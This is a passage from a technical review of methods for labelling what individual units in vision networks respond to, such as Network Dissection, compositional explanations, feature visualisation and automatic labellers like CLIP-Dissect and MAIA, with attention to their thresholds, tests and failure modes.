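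The strict threshold also limits how high the score can go. A mask covering 0.5% of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that covers 5%, even if the whole mask is inside the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the IoU can't reach 0.04. This limit affects colours most. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and a unit that detects it perfectly scores about 0.055 at best. A perfect detector of something small and rare could score far higher. Ranking colour units and object units together by IoU would therefore be a misleading way to compare their feature selectivity.

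### Colours early, objects late

Bau and colleagues had people check the labels for units in AlexNet, trained on 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, raters saw 15 pictures with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. They first judged descriptions written by other people, which gave a set of interpretable units, and then judged the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, breaks the results down by kind of concept. The counts below cover units that people could interpret, whether or not their IoU was above 0.04.

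| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

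Colour units make up 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer but only 6% in the last, where object units make up 59%. Texture units have their largest share, 42%, in the second layer. Part units are rare in every layer. Researchers testing colour or texture units therefore have to look mainly at the early and middle layers, where the 2018 finding about class selectivity is also best supported.

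The automatic labels are least reliable for textures. Raters accepted between 26% and 58% of the texture labels, depending on the layer. In the fifth layer, they accepted 39% of the texture labels and 75% of the object labels. These percentages exclude units that people couldn't interpret. Raters confirmed the labels of only about 138 of the 256 units in the fifth layer.

A rejected label can still be reasonable. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method chose "chequered" where people wrote "windows", and for another it chose "crosswalk" where they wrote "horizontal lines". In each case, the two labels describe much the same pattern. Still, an experimenter who ablated every unit with a texture label would remove many that people wouldn't describe that way.

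Whole layers show a similar order. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, collected 1,000 pictures of clothes in ten colours and 1,000 in ten patterns, such as stripes and paisley. They classified each picture by finding the five others with the most similar activations in a ResNet-50. Accuracy peaked at 93.7% for colour, in the second of five blocks, and at 93.9% for texture, in the fourth. But the last block still gave 78.4% for colour, where guessing would give 10%. If colour units are as rare there as in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, much of the information about colour must be spread over units that nobody would label with a colour, and removing the few colour units might do little harm.

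### What the network was trained for

Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of different concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which ranked just below ResNet.

The training task also affected which detectors a network had. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the things in it. Bau and colleagues also tested networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors, which makes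 sense because its input had no colour.

Units can also change their concept when the task changes. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Of the rest, a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. The new concept often resembled the old one in colour or texture.

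These results suggest that networks tend to learn the concepts their task requires, but some details of training also affect how many detectors of each kind they form. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, it had far fewer detectors, although its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

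Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation has the same effect on class selectivity, so this finding holds for both classes and features. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to mix concepts across units. They had found that randomly mixing a layer's units destroys most detectors without losing any information. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

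### Whether more detectors make a better network

Networks with more unique object detectors also tended to be better at recognising human actions, though Morcos and colleagues thought this link might only reflect network size and depth. Bau and colleagues measured recognition by training a simple classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to distinguish 40 actions. Zhou and colleagues found a similar correlation on three other image datasets.

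Zhou and colleagues themselves list a possible bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of the count. An experiment in the original paper also supports the objection about size. Bau and colleagues increased the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 and removed the fully connected layers above it. The new network had many more detectors, but its accuracy on scenes was half a percentage point lower.

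But network size can't fully explain the trend. The networks trained without human labels were nearly all versions of AlexNet, and they had fewer object detectors and did worse than the AlexNets trained with labels. Still, training on a large labelled dataset could improve a network and give it object detectors without the detectors causing the improvement. Two ResNet-152 networks also went against the trend. The one trained on ImageNet did best of all the networks on human actions, although it had fewer unique object detectors than the one trained on scenes.

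### Object parts in AlexNet

Parts fall between textures and whole objects. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) searched an AlexNet trained to find objects in photographs for 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a bicycle's wheel and a cat's ear.

They placed a box at every peak of a unit's feature map and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the labelled part was at least 0.4, ten times the cut-off in *Network Dissection*. They then computed each unit's average precision, which is high when a unit finds many examples of the part with few false alarms. Because the raw boxes were usually too big, they trained a correction for each unit and part that moved and resized the boxes. In the fifth layer, the best single unit's average precision, averaged over all parts, was 6.1 out of 100 without the correction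 and 19.0 with it.

They also searched for the best combination of units for each part, which raised the average to 24.2. For 34 of the 105 parts, the best combination had an average precision above 30, which counted as a match. Most of these matches therefore involve several units, but the best combination for a person's head (58.2) and hair (30.6) was a single unit.

Thirty-four is modest, given that the researchers made the test easy by looking only inside the boxes of objects that have the part and by using pictures from the network's own training set. Results were much better for large parts than for small ones. When the researchers ignored false alarms and asked only whether a combination found more than half of the examples, the number rose to 71. Many part detectors thus respond fairly reliably to the part but also respond to other things.

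An AlexNet trained on scenes had weaker part detectors than one trained on ImageNet, with average precisions of 18.1 and 23.2 for the best combinations. Bau and colleagues found more concepts overall after training on scenes, but their count includes whole objects and scenes. Both results would make sense if parts help a network to recognise objects and objects help it to recognise scenes.

Because the list of parts was incomplete, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had people judge all 256 units in the fifth layer. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures with the strongest activation and decided whether the unit responded to the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, only 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of a given object, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour.

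This result isn't directly comparable with the 194 interpretable units out of 256 in the same layer of the scene network, because the questions were different. An excellent wheel detector would still count as uninterpretable for cats, since it wouldn't be expected to respond consistently to them. The share of units that respond to a part of at least one kind of object must therefore be higher than 7%. Some units also seemed to represent different parts on different objects. One responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, possibly because these share a feature that people don't have a word for.

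Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's score for the correct object fell. On average, about nine of the 256 units clearly affected the score for a given kind of object, and 40% of these units responded to a part, compared with 7% of all units. This is early evidence that part-selective units matter more than others. However, units that affect the score for an object may also respond to that object more strongly and consistently, which would make them easier for annotators to name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured the score for one kind of object, whereas Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes.

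### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Many units don't match any single word. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by allowing formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts and the same 0.5% threshold. Because there are too many formulas to test them all, they used a beam search that started with single concepts, added one concept at a time, and kept only the ten formulas with the highest IoU after each step.

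The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, only a little above the cut-off for a detector, and rose to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some improvement is unavoidable, because a search that allows long formulas also includes the short ones. Longer formulas can also fit chance patterns in the dataset more easily. The formulas themselves are therefore better evidence than the higher score.

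One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but not football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. An experimenter who ablated it and tested the network only on bullrings would miss most of the damage.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to something recognisable that the words didn't name. For instance, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which had no label of their own. The remaining ten responded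 to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. Mu and Andreas were judging their own formulas, so the percentages are best taken as rough.

They also compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. The correlation was 0.31, so the network tended to be more accurate when units with clear labels were active. This doesn't show that the units caused the correct answers, since an ordinary, uncluttered photograph of a kitchen may be easy both to classify and to match with labels. In a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units with the clearest labels there responded to superficial clues, such as the word "sleeping", that often lead to wrong answers. The relation between clear labels and accuracy therefore seems to depend on what the units detect.

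### Where the labels go wrong

A highly selective unit can get a low score because its concept is not on the list. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a room's corner and a wooden stool's leg. The leg is so specific that a unit detecting it would have a low IoU for "chair". The annotators in the study of parts named 29 parts that were missing from the labelled set, including a car's grill and a bicycle's spokes. This is a serious problem for an ablation study, because such units would be put in the comparison group of supposedly unselective units. If they are important to the network, the difference between the two groups will look smaller than it is.

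The threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. Both get the expected label with the strict threshold, but with a looser one their best match is the colour brown. Loose thresholds make matches to colours, textures and large regions more likely, partly because a larger mask raises the highest possible IoU for common concepts. A threshold stricter than 0.5% misses some objects. Bau and colleagues report that the cut-off of 0.04 matters less, since other values change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. That is reassuring for comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help to decide whether a particular unit is selective.

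A strict threshold also ignores most of a unit's activity. A unit may be strongly active for horses and moderately active for brown furniture, and later layers receive both signals. Ablating the unit removes both, so the resulting damage may come from losing the furniture signal. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. This describes the unit more fully, but no longer gives an experimenter one label per unit.

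The cut-off of 0.04 lets in weak matches, such as the "bus" unit that Gale and colleagues tested, which had no buses among its top photographs. Giving each unit only its highest-scoring label also hides its other matches, even those that scored almost as high, unless the experimenter records their scores. For example, one unit in GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and a single label leaves one of them out.

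Labels can also be missing from individual pictures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations (2025)* works out how several scores change when labels are missing at random. If half of the wheel labels are missing in the earlier example, the labelled wheels cover 1,500 pixels and share 125 with the mask. The IoU falls from 0.053 to 125 / 3,375, or 0.037, and the unit no longer counts as a detector, although the unit hasn't changed.

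The same sensitivity is useful for choosing between labels. The paper calls the hit rate precision, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The hit rate stays the same when half of the labels are removed at random, so it can't distinguish a label that covers all of a unit's wheels from one that covers a random half of them. IoU is higher for the complete label. Adding wheel labels at random also lowers IoU, as long as the unit's mask is small. IoU is therefore a reasonable score for comparing labels of the same kind, even if a fixed cut-off is a poor test of selectivity.

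### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still compares a unit's activity with a concept but has changed several other parts of the method. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* credits Oikarinen and colleagues with a framework that divides most labelling methods into three parts: how they represent the unit's activity, how they decide where the concept is present, and how they score the match. This division makes it easier to see which part a new paper improves.

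Mu and Andreas could not be sure they had found the best formula for each unit, because beam search can discard a formula that would later have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons (2025)* breaks the IoU into parts that let the search rule out many formulas without testing them, and it guarantees finding the formula with the highest IoU. That formula can only use the available labels, so the guarantee doesn't help when the right concept is missing.

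*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment (2025)* addresses the missing concepts by using image models that can outline things from a written description. In one comparison, the average IoU was 0.077 with human labels and between 0.189 and 0.276 with five different outlining models. Detection accuracy, a second measure, rose only from 0.362 to between 0.366 and 0.377. The higher IoU may therefore come partly from outlines that cover a different area, not only from better descriptions. The outlining models can also confuse fur with carpet in the same way as the unit does, which would make the label look more accurate than it is.

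Units in fully connected layers are still hard to label because they have no feature map to lay over the picture. *CoSy (2024)* notes that Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas need outlined concepts and apply mainly to convolutional units. *LINE (2026)* uses a language model and an image generator to propose labels, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list, but it works less well for specialised pictures, such as medical scans, that these models may not handle. Its description of a polysemantic unit may also cover only one of the things the unit responds to, as the label "bullring" did in 2020.

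## Finding what a unit responds to without a fixed list of labels

A unit may respond to something missing from Broden, such as a bicycle's spokes or a set of vertical rails. To describe such a unit, researchers collect or create pictures that activate it strongly. A person or a second network then writes a label for what the pictures have in common. The label is a guess based on a handful of pictures, so it needs a separate test before anyone uses it to choose units for an ablation.

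### Collecting the images that activate a unit most

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues developed a systematic way to find what a unit responds to in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They ran about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. For each unit, they kept the photographs that activated it most.

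A photograph shows many things, so they next had to find the region that had activated the unit. They made about 5,000 copies of each top photograph, each with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels covered in a different place. If covering a patch changed the activation a lot, the unit was responding to something there. They averaged the results over the top photographs to estimate how large an area the unit uses. Near the end of the convolutional layers, a unit can in principle receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but in the scene network the area it used was only about 72 pixels wide.

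Paid workers then looked at the active regions of each unit's top 60 photographs. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers also mixed in three pictures with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit their answers. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the pictures fitted the theme. Gale and colleagues later applied the same 75% standard to their monarch unit.

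Several units often responded to the same theme. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. Ablating only one lamp unit would therefore reveal little about how much the network relies on lamps.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the scene network had units for some objects and not others. The number of units per object correlated with how common the object was (0.54), and more strongly with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a type of scene (0.84). This is further evidence that networks tend to learn the concepts their task requires.

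Looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly is the best place to start when researchers have no idea what the unit responds to, because the method needs only a large collection of images and someone to look at them. It can't separate features that always occur together in the collection, such as a ladybird's shape and colour.

### Creating an image by gradient ascent

Researchers can also have a computer construct a picture that activates the unit. This is called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. In one common version, the computer looks for the picture $x^*$ given by

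$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ a(x) + \alpha \log P(x) \right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for picture $x$, $P(x)$ is the picture's probability under a separate model of natural images, and $\alpha$ sets how much that probability counts. The computer starts with random noise and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the total, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. The network's weights stay fixed. Without the second term, the result often looks like noise to a person, even though it activates the unit strongly.

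When the photographs that most activate a unit combine several features, a synthesised image is more useful. If the photographs all show red ladybirds, for example, the unit could be responding to the colour or to the insect. The computer can add red to a synthesised image without adding a ladybird, so an image of plain red would suggest that the unit detects colour.

A single best image can still be misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* repeats an example from Huszár, in which a unit responds to random noise that looks like television static. Images of static vary around a uniform grey, and a search for the single best image may produce their average, a plain grey square that doesn't reveal that the unit detects static.

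### Telling texture detectors from shape detectors

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) created many images per unit because of a similar problem with cells in the visual cortex. "Simple" cells respond to stripes of a certain width and angle only if the light and dark bars fall in particular places, while "complex" cells respond wherever the bars fall. Gradient ascent can produce the same striped image for both, which hides the main difference between them.

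Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of $n$ images together, maximising

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first two terms reward strong activation and natural-looking images, as before. The third rewards variety, using the distance $d$ between the two most similar images in the batch, measured from the activations of the layer below. The average distance would not work as well, because it could be large even if the batch were just two groups of near-identical images.

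If $\lambda$ is too large, the images become varied but no longer activate the unit. The researchers tried a range of values and chose, for each unit, the largest one that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In one middle layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, this made the images two to about 100 times more varied by the distance measure. Units in an untrained copy of the network allowed much less variety, so this tolerance for variety must come from training.

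The images suggested two kinds of unit, which Cadena and colleagues call texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the position or direction of the grid lines. One shape detector responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, and the shape's size and colour could vary somewhat. The researchers devised a test for each kind.

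The texture test uses an image twice as wide as the unit's receptive field, optimised so that every crop activates the unit. This works for the grid unit, because any piece of a grid is still a grid, but not for the circle unit, which needs the circle in one place. The texture score is the average activation for the crops divided by the average for the varied images.

The shape test averaged the varied images in pairs, pixel by pixel, and measured how well the blends activated the unit. Blending two versions of the same circle leaves a recognisable circle, whereas blending two shifted grids destroys the grid. Units that scored high on one test tended to score low on the other, most clearly in the third block of layers. Many units fell between the extremes, so texture and shape detectors are the two ends of a range.

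This is probably the best available procedure for choosing texture units to ablate, because it tests whether position matters. Network Dissection doesn't test that, and could give a texture label to a unit that needs one stripe in one place. However, almost no units in the early layers of ResNet-50 passed the texture test. The 2018 experiments on class selectivity used ResNet-50 as their ImageNet network, so an ablation study of texture detectors in VGG-19 would not be directly comparable to them.

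Cadena and colleagues maximised a unit's activation at a single position in the feature map. Many other researchers maximise the whole map, which favours a repeating pattern whatever the unit detects. When Cadena and colleagues maximised the whole map for a unit that responds to a circle with rays coming out, they got an image filled with slanted edges. An experimenter can still treat the whole map as one unit for ablation, but should create the images for one position.

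### How far synthesised images help people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from such images. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature map in GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates it. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one example, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

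Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using feature maps that other researchers had picked as especially clear. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same overall result. The two new photographs always came from the top and bottom of the activation range, which made the task as easy as possible, so the 92% accuracy doesn't show that people could predict intermediate activations.

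Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran a large study of the same kind, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), whose title is its main result. Participants predicted activations from example images without any written labels, according to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Zimmermann's study and the earlier one therefore test whether people can recognise what a unit responds to, which is easier than naming it.

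Gale and colleagues made 100 synthesised images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked five or six people per unit whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, to name it. People said yes 71% of the time for output units, but only 22% of the time for units in the last convolutional layer. In that convolutional layer, at least 80% of a unit's raters said yes for only 4% of the units. Where people agreed on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in only 34% of cases.

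These low figures are weak evidence about feature selectivity, because people were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A perfect fur detector would have counted as uninterpretable. The mismatched names are more worrying. For one unit, people wrote "dogs" and the top photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

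### When a synthesised image has little to do with photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the image synthesised to activate a unit can be completely unrelated to what the unit normally responds to. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during gradient ascent with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit still responds to photographs as the original did, for example to feathers, but it responds to something else in artificial images, so gradient ascent produces a picture of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the synthesised images of all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

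Nobody is likely to have tampered with the network in an ordinary ablation study, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested unaltered networks. They reasoned that a good synthesised image for the "cat" output should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But they found that synthesised images mostly take a different path through the network from photographs. This is a good reason to use synthesised images for ideas about what a unit detects, and to test those ideas on photographs. The researchers still consider the images a useful tool.

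### Labels written by a second network

A single layer can have 2,048 units, too many for a person to inspect one by one, so automatic labelling is better when a study needs labels for whole layers, as an ablation study usually does.

MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) starts with the images that activate a unit most. A small network trained for the task then writes a description of them. MILAN chooses wording that is more likely for these images than for images in general, so it is less likely to use a phrase that would suit almost any picture.

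CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2023), uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits a picture. The user supplies a list of words, which can be as broad as the 20,000 most common words in English. CLIP rates how well each word fits each probe image, and the method selects the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations across those images. The list is still finite, but unlike Bau and colleagues' Broden dataset, it doesn't require people to mark where each word applies in thousands of pictures.

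Oikarinen and Weng later introduced Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. A unit with that label should respond more to dogs than to cats, and the label is meant to predict weak activations as well as strong ones. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses a large language model to write a description from the unit's top-activating images. MAIA (2024) gives a language model tools to inspect those images, generate new ones, or edit an image and see whether the activation changes. MAIA's method is the closest of these to what a careful human researcher would do, but it cost Oikarinen and colleagues $65 to label 100 units in one network and $116 in another.

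*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how the approach spread from image classifiers to language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed automatic labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Others have since applied the approach to networks that handle both images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares labels based on five of a unit's top 20 samples with labels based on five random samples. Labels from the top samples predicted activations better, scoring 0.160 against 0.140 for visual units and 0.240 against 0.149 for text units. But the test samples also came from the top 20, which favors those labels and leaves the rest of the activation range untested.

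In *Letting the neural code speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) wrote descriptions of what activates and what suppresses cells in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4, and generated images from the descriptions. For 96.1% of V4 cells, images meant to activate the cell produced a response above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images, compared with about 10% of cells for random images. The method relies on "digital twins", computer models that imitate the cells, so these figures probably describe the models' responses rather than the cells' own. In V1, which handles simpler features, what suppresses a cell was harder to describe.

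### Tests for a label

A label should be tested on images that were not used to produce it. Otherwise, it may describe a coincidence in the original images. The choice of test images and score also affects which mistakes the test can detect.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

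| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The usual test, in which people check a label against the top images, measures only the first column. It can't detect a label that is too broad, so "animal" does as well as "pet". A label that is too narrow, such as "dog", gets full marks in the second column. Both mistakes are common. A unit that responds only to flying birds may get the label "bird", which is too broad, and one that responds to both cats and lorries may get the label "cat", which is too narrow.

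The paper tested whether each of 18 scores could detect that half of the correct labels were missing, or that there were twice as many labels as there should be. Only five scores passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. The researchers also tested whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct label is known, such as those in the output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88 and the top-image test 0.67.

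Computing a correlation requires predicting from the label which images will activate the unit. People can do this by marking the images that fit the label, or an image model can do it more cheaply. The images must cover the unit's whole range of activation. Some studies save money by taking half of the images from those that activate the unit most and half at random, which makes the test much like the top-image test. With images chosen this way, correlation detected the surplus labels for only 60% of units, instead of nearly 100%.

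When suitable photographs are hard to find, researchers can test a label with generated images. *CoSy* gives the label to an image generator, runs the network on the resulting images, and compares the unit's activations with those for a control set of photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control photograph does. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. For output units in four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels.

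This test works well for detecting labels that are plainly wrong, but it can miss labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", the generator will produce black cats, and all of them will activate the unit. To find the mistake, the experimenter also has to look at photographs that activate the unit but don't fit the label.

### A label that fits the top images and little else

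AlexNet's monarch unit shows how much the choice of test matters. Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most, and Gale and colleagues also give enough data on its other activations to test the label "monarch" on all 721,536 photographs in the collection.

The unit's activation was zero for 596,734 of the images and above zero for the remaining 120,000 or so. Only 1,169 of the images that activated it were monarchs. The strongest activation was 95, but the average for monarchs was 39, so a typical monarch ranks far below the top 60.

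| Test of the label "monarch" | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the top 60 photographs | 98% |
| Monarchs among all photographs that activate the unit | about 1% |
| Monarchs that activate the unit at all | 94% |
| Other photographs that activate the unit at all | about 17% |
| Correlation between showing a monarch and activating the unit | below 0.1 |

The label passes the top-image test almost perfectly. It would also do well on a test like the one in *CoSy* that used real images of monarchs instead of generated ones. At the best threshold, the unit's hit rate is 82 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, so the AUC is at least 0.82. But the label does almost nothing to explain why the unit is active for the other 120,000 or so photographs.

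Monarchs are rare in the collection, which partly explains the low correlation. But ablating this "monarch detector" would also remove a signal that later layers receive for about one photograph in six. To find a better label, the experimenter could collect photographs of other things that produce activations near 39 and look for what they share with monarchs.

### How the automatic methods compare

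Two recent benchmarks compare automatic labeling methods on units whose correct labels nobody knows. *CoSy* tested 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Oikarinen and colleagues had people judge labels for 100 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer, a newer type of network without convolutional layers like AlexNet's. Both benchmarks include INVERT, a method that chooses the class label that best separates images that activate the unit from images that don't.

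| Method | AUC in *CoSy* (ResNet-50, ImageNet) | Average correlation in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | not tested | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | not tested | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | not tested | 0.120 |
| MILAN | 0.44 | not tested |

The human study covered the whole range of activation. Having three people check one label against every image would cost about $600, so Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers 90 images per label, favoring those likely to affect the correlation and correcting for this choice afterwards. Workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, and at that rate mistaken sightings of a rare feature can easily outnumber real ones. The researchers therefore combined two workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the feature was to be present. The whole study cost $720 instead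 of an estimated $108,000.

Some of those prior estimates came from SigLIP, an image-and-text model also used to produce the Linear Explanations labels. This could have favoured Linear Explanations, but it came first in both networks even when the researchers used the same prior for every image. The researchers think it won because it is designed to explain the whole range of activation, while the language-model methods focus on the images that activate a unit most and produce labels that are too specific. INVERT dropped from its first place in *CoSy* because it chooses its labels by AUC, which gave it an advantage on the AUC test used there.

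Correlations between 0.12 and 0.20 are low even for the best method, partly because the workers made mistakes and partly because each label had to be a single concept. In an automatic version of the test on the ResNet-50, allowing Linear Explanations to combine several class labels raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.29. A one-word label from any of these methods is therefore a weak basis for sorting units into "fur-selective" and "not fur-selective".

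Labels for early layers are probably worse. When *CoSy* compared the layers of a ResNet-18, all the methods generally scored lower in the early ones, and MILAN and FALCON, another method based on CLIP, did no better than chance. Part of the drop may come from the test, which uses generated images, because an image generator can draw a submarine more easily than "white areas". But ablation studies most need reliable feature labels in the early and middle layers, where the finding about class selectivity is firmest. For colour, orientation and simple textures, experimenters can avoid written labels by measuring each unit's response to gratings, recoloured photographs or the varied images of Cadena and colleagues.

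## Checking whether a single unit is the right thing to label

All of these methods describe one unit at a time, but a network can also store a feature as a pattern across several units. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the units below it, so it can respond to a pattern as easily as to a single unit.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, both with an activation of 1 for a plain picture. Wheels raise both activations by 1, while fur raises A's by 1 and lowers B's by 1.

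| Picture | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels and fur | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Unit A responds equally to pictures with only wheels and pictures with only fur, and unit B responds equally to plain pictures and pictures with both features. But A + B is 4 for every picture with wheels and 2 for every other picture, and A − B separates pictures with fur from those without just as well. The layer therefore contains perfect detectors for both wheels and fur, but each is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, unit A has an index of only 0.25 for either feature, so someone searching unit by unit would pass it over.

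### Random directions and the rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that individual units deserve special attention. They collected the images that most activate individual units in AlexNet and in a network trained on MNIST, and did the same for random directions, each of which gives every unit in the layer a random weight. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. For example, the images for one random direction were digits with a round stroke at the top.

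If Szegedy and colleagues are right, an experimenter has no more reason to ablate a unit labelled "fur" than to ablate a random mixture of units. But they judged by eye from a short row of top images, and they acknowledge that such images don't explain how the network behaves on other images. Similar images produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the images that most strongly activate almost any direction will probably resemble one another.

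Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection, which scores a detector on all of Broden. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained AlexNet. A rotation replaces the units with new perpendicular axes. In the two-unit example, a 45-degree rotation gives one axis along A + B and another along A − B, turning two muddled units into two clean detectors. With 256 units, each new axis is a mixture of all the old ones.

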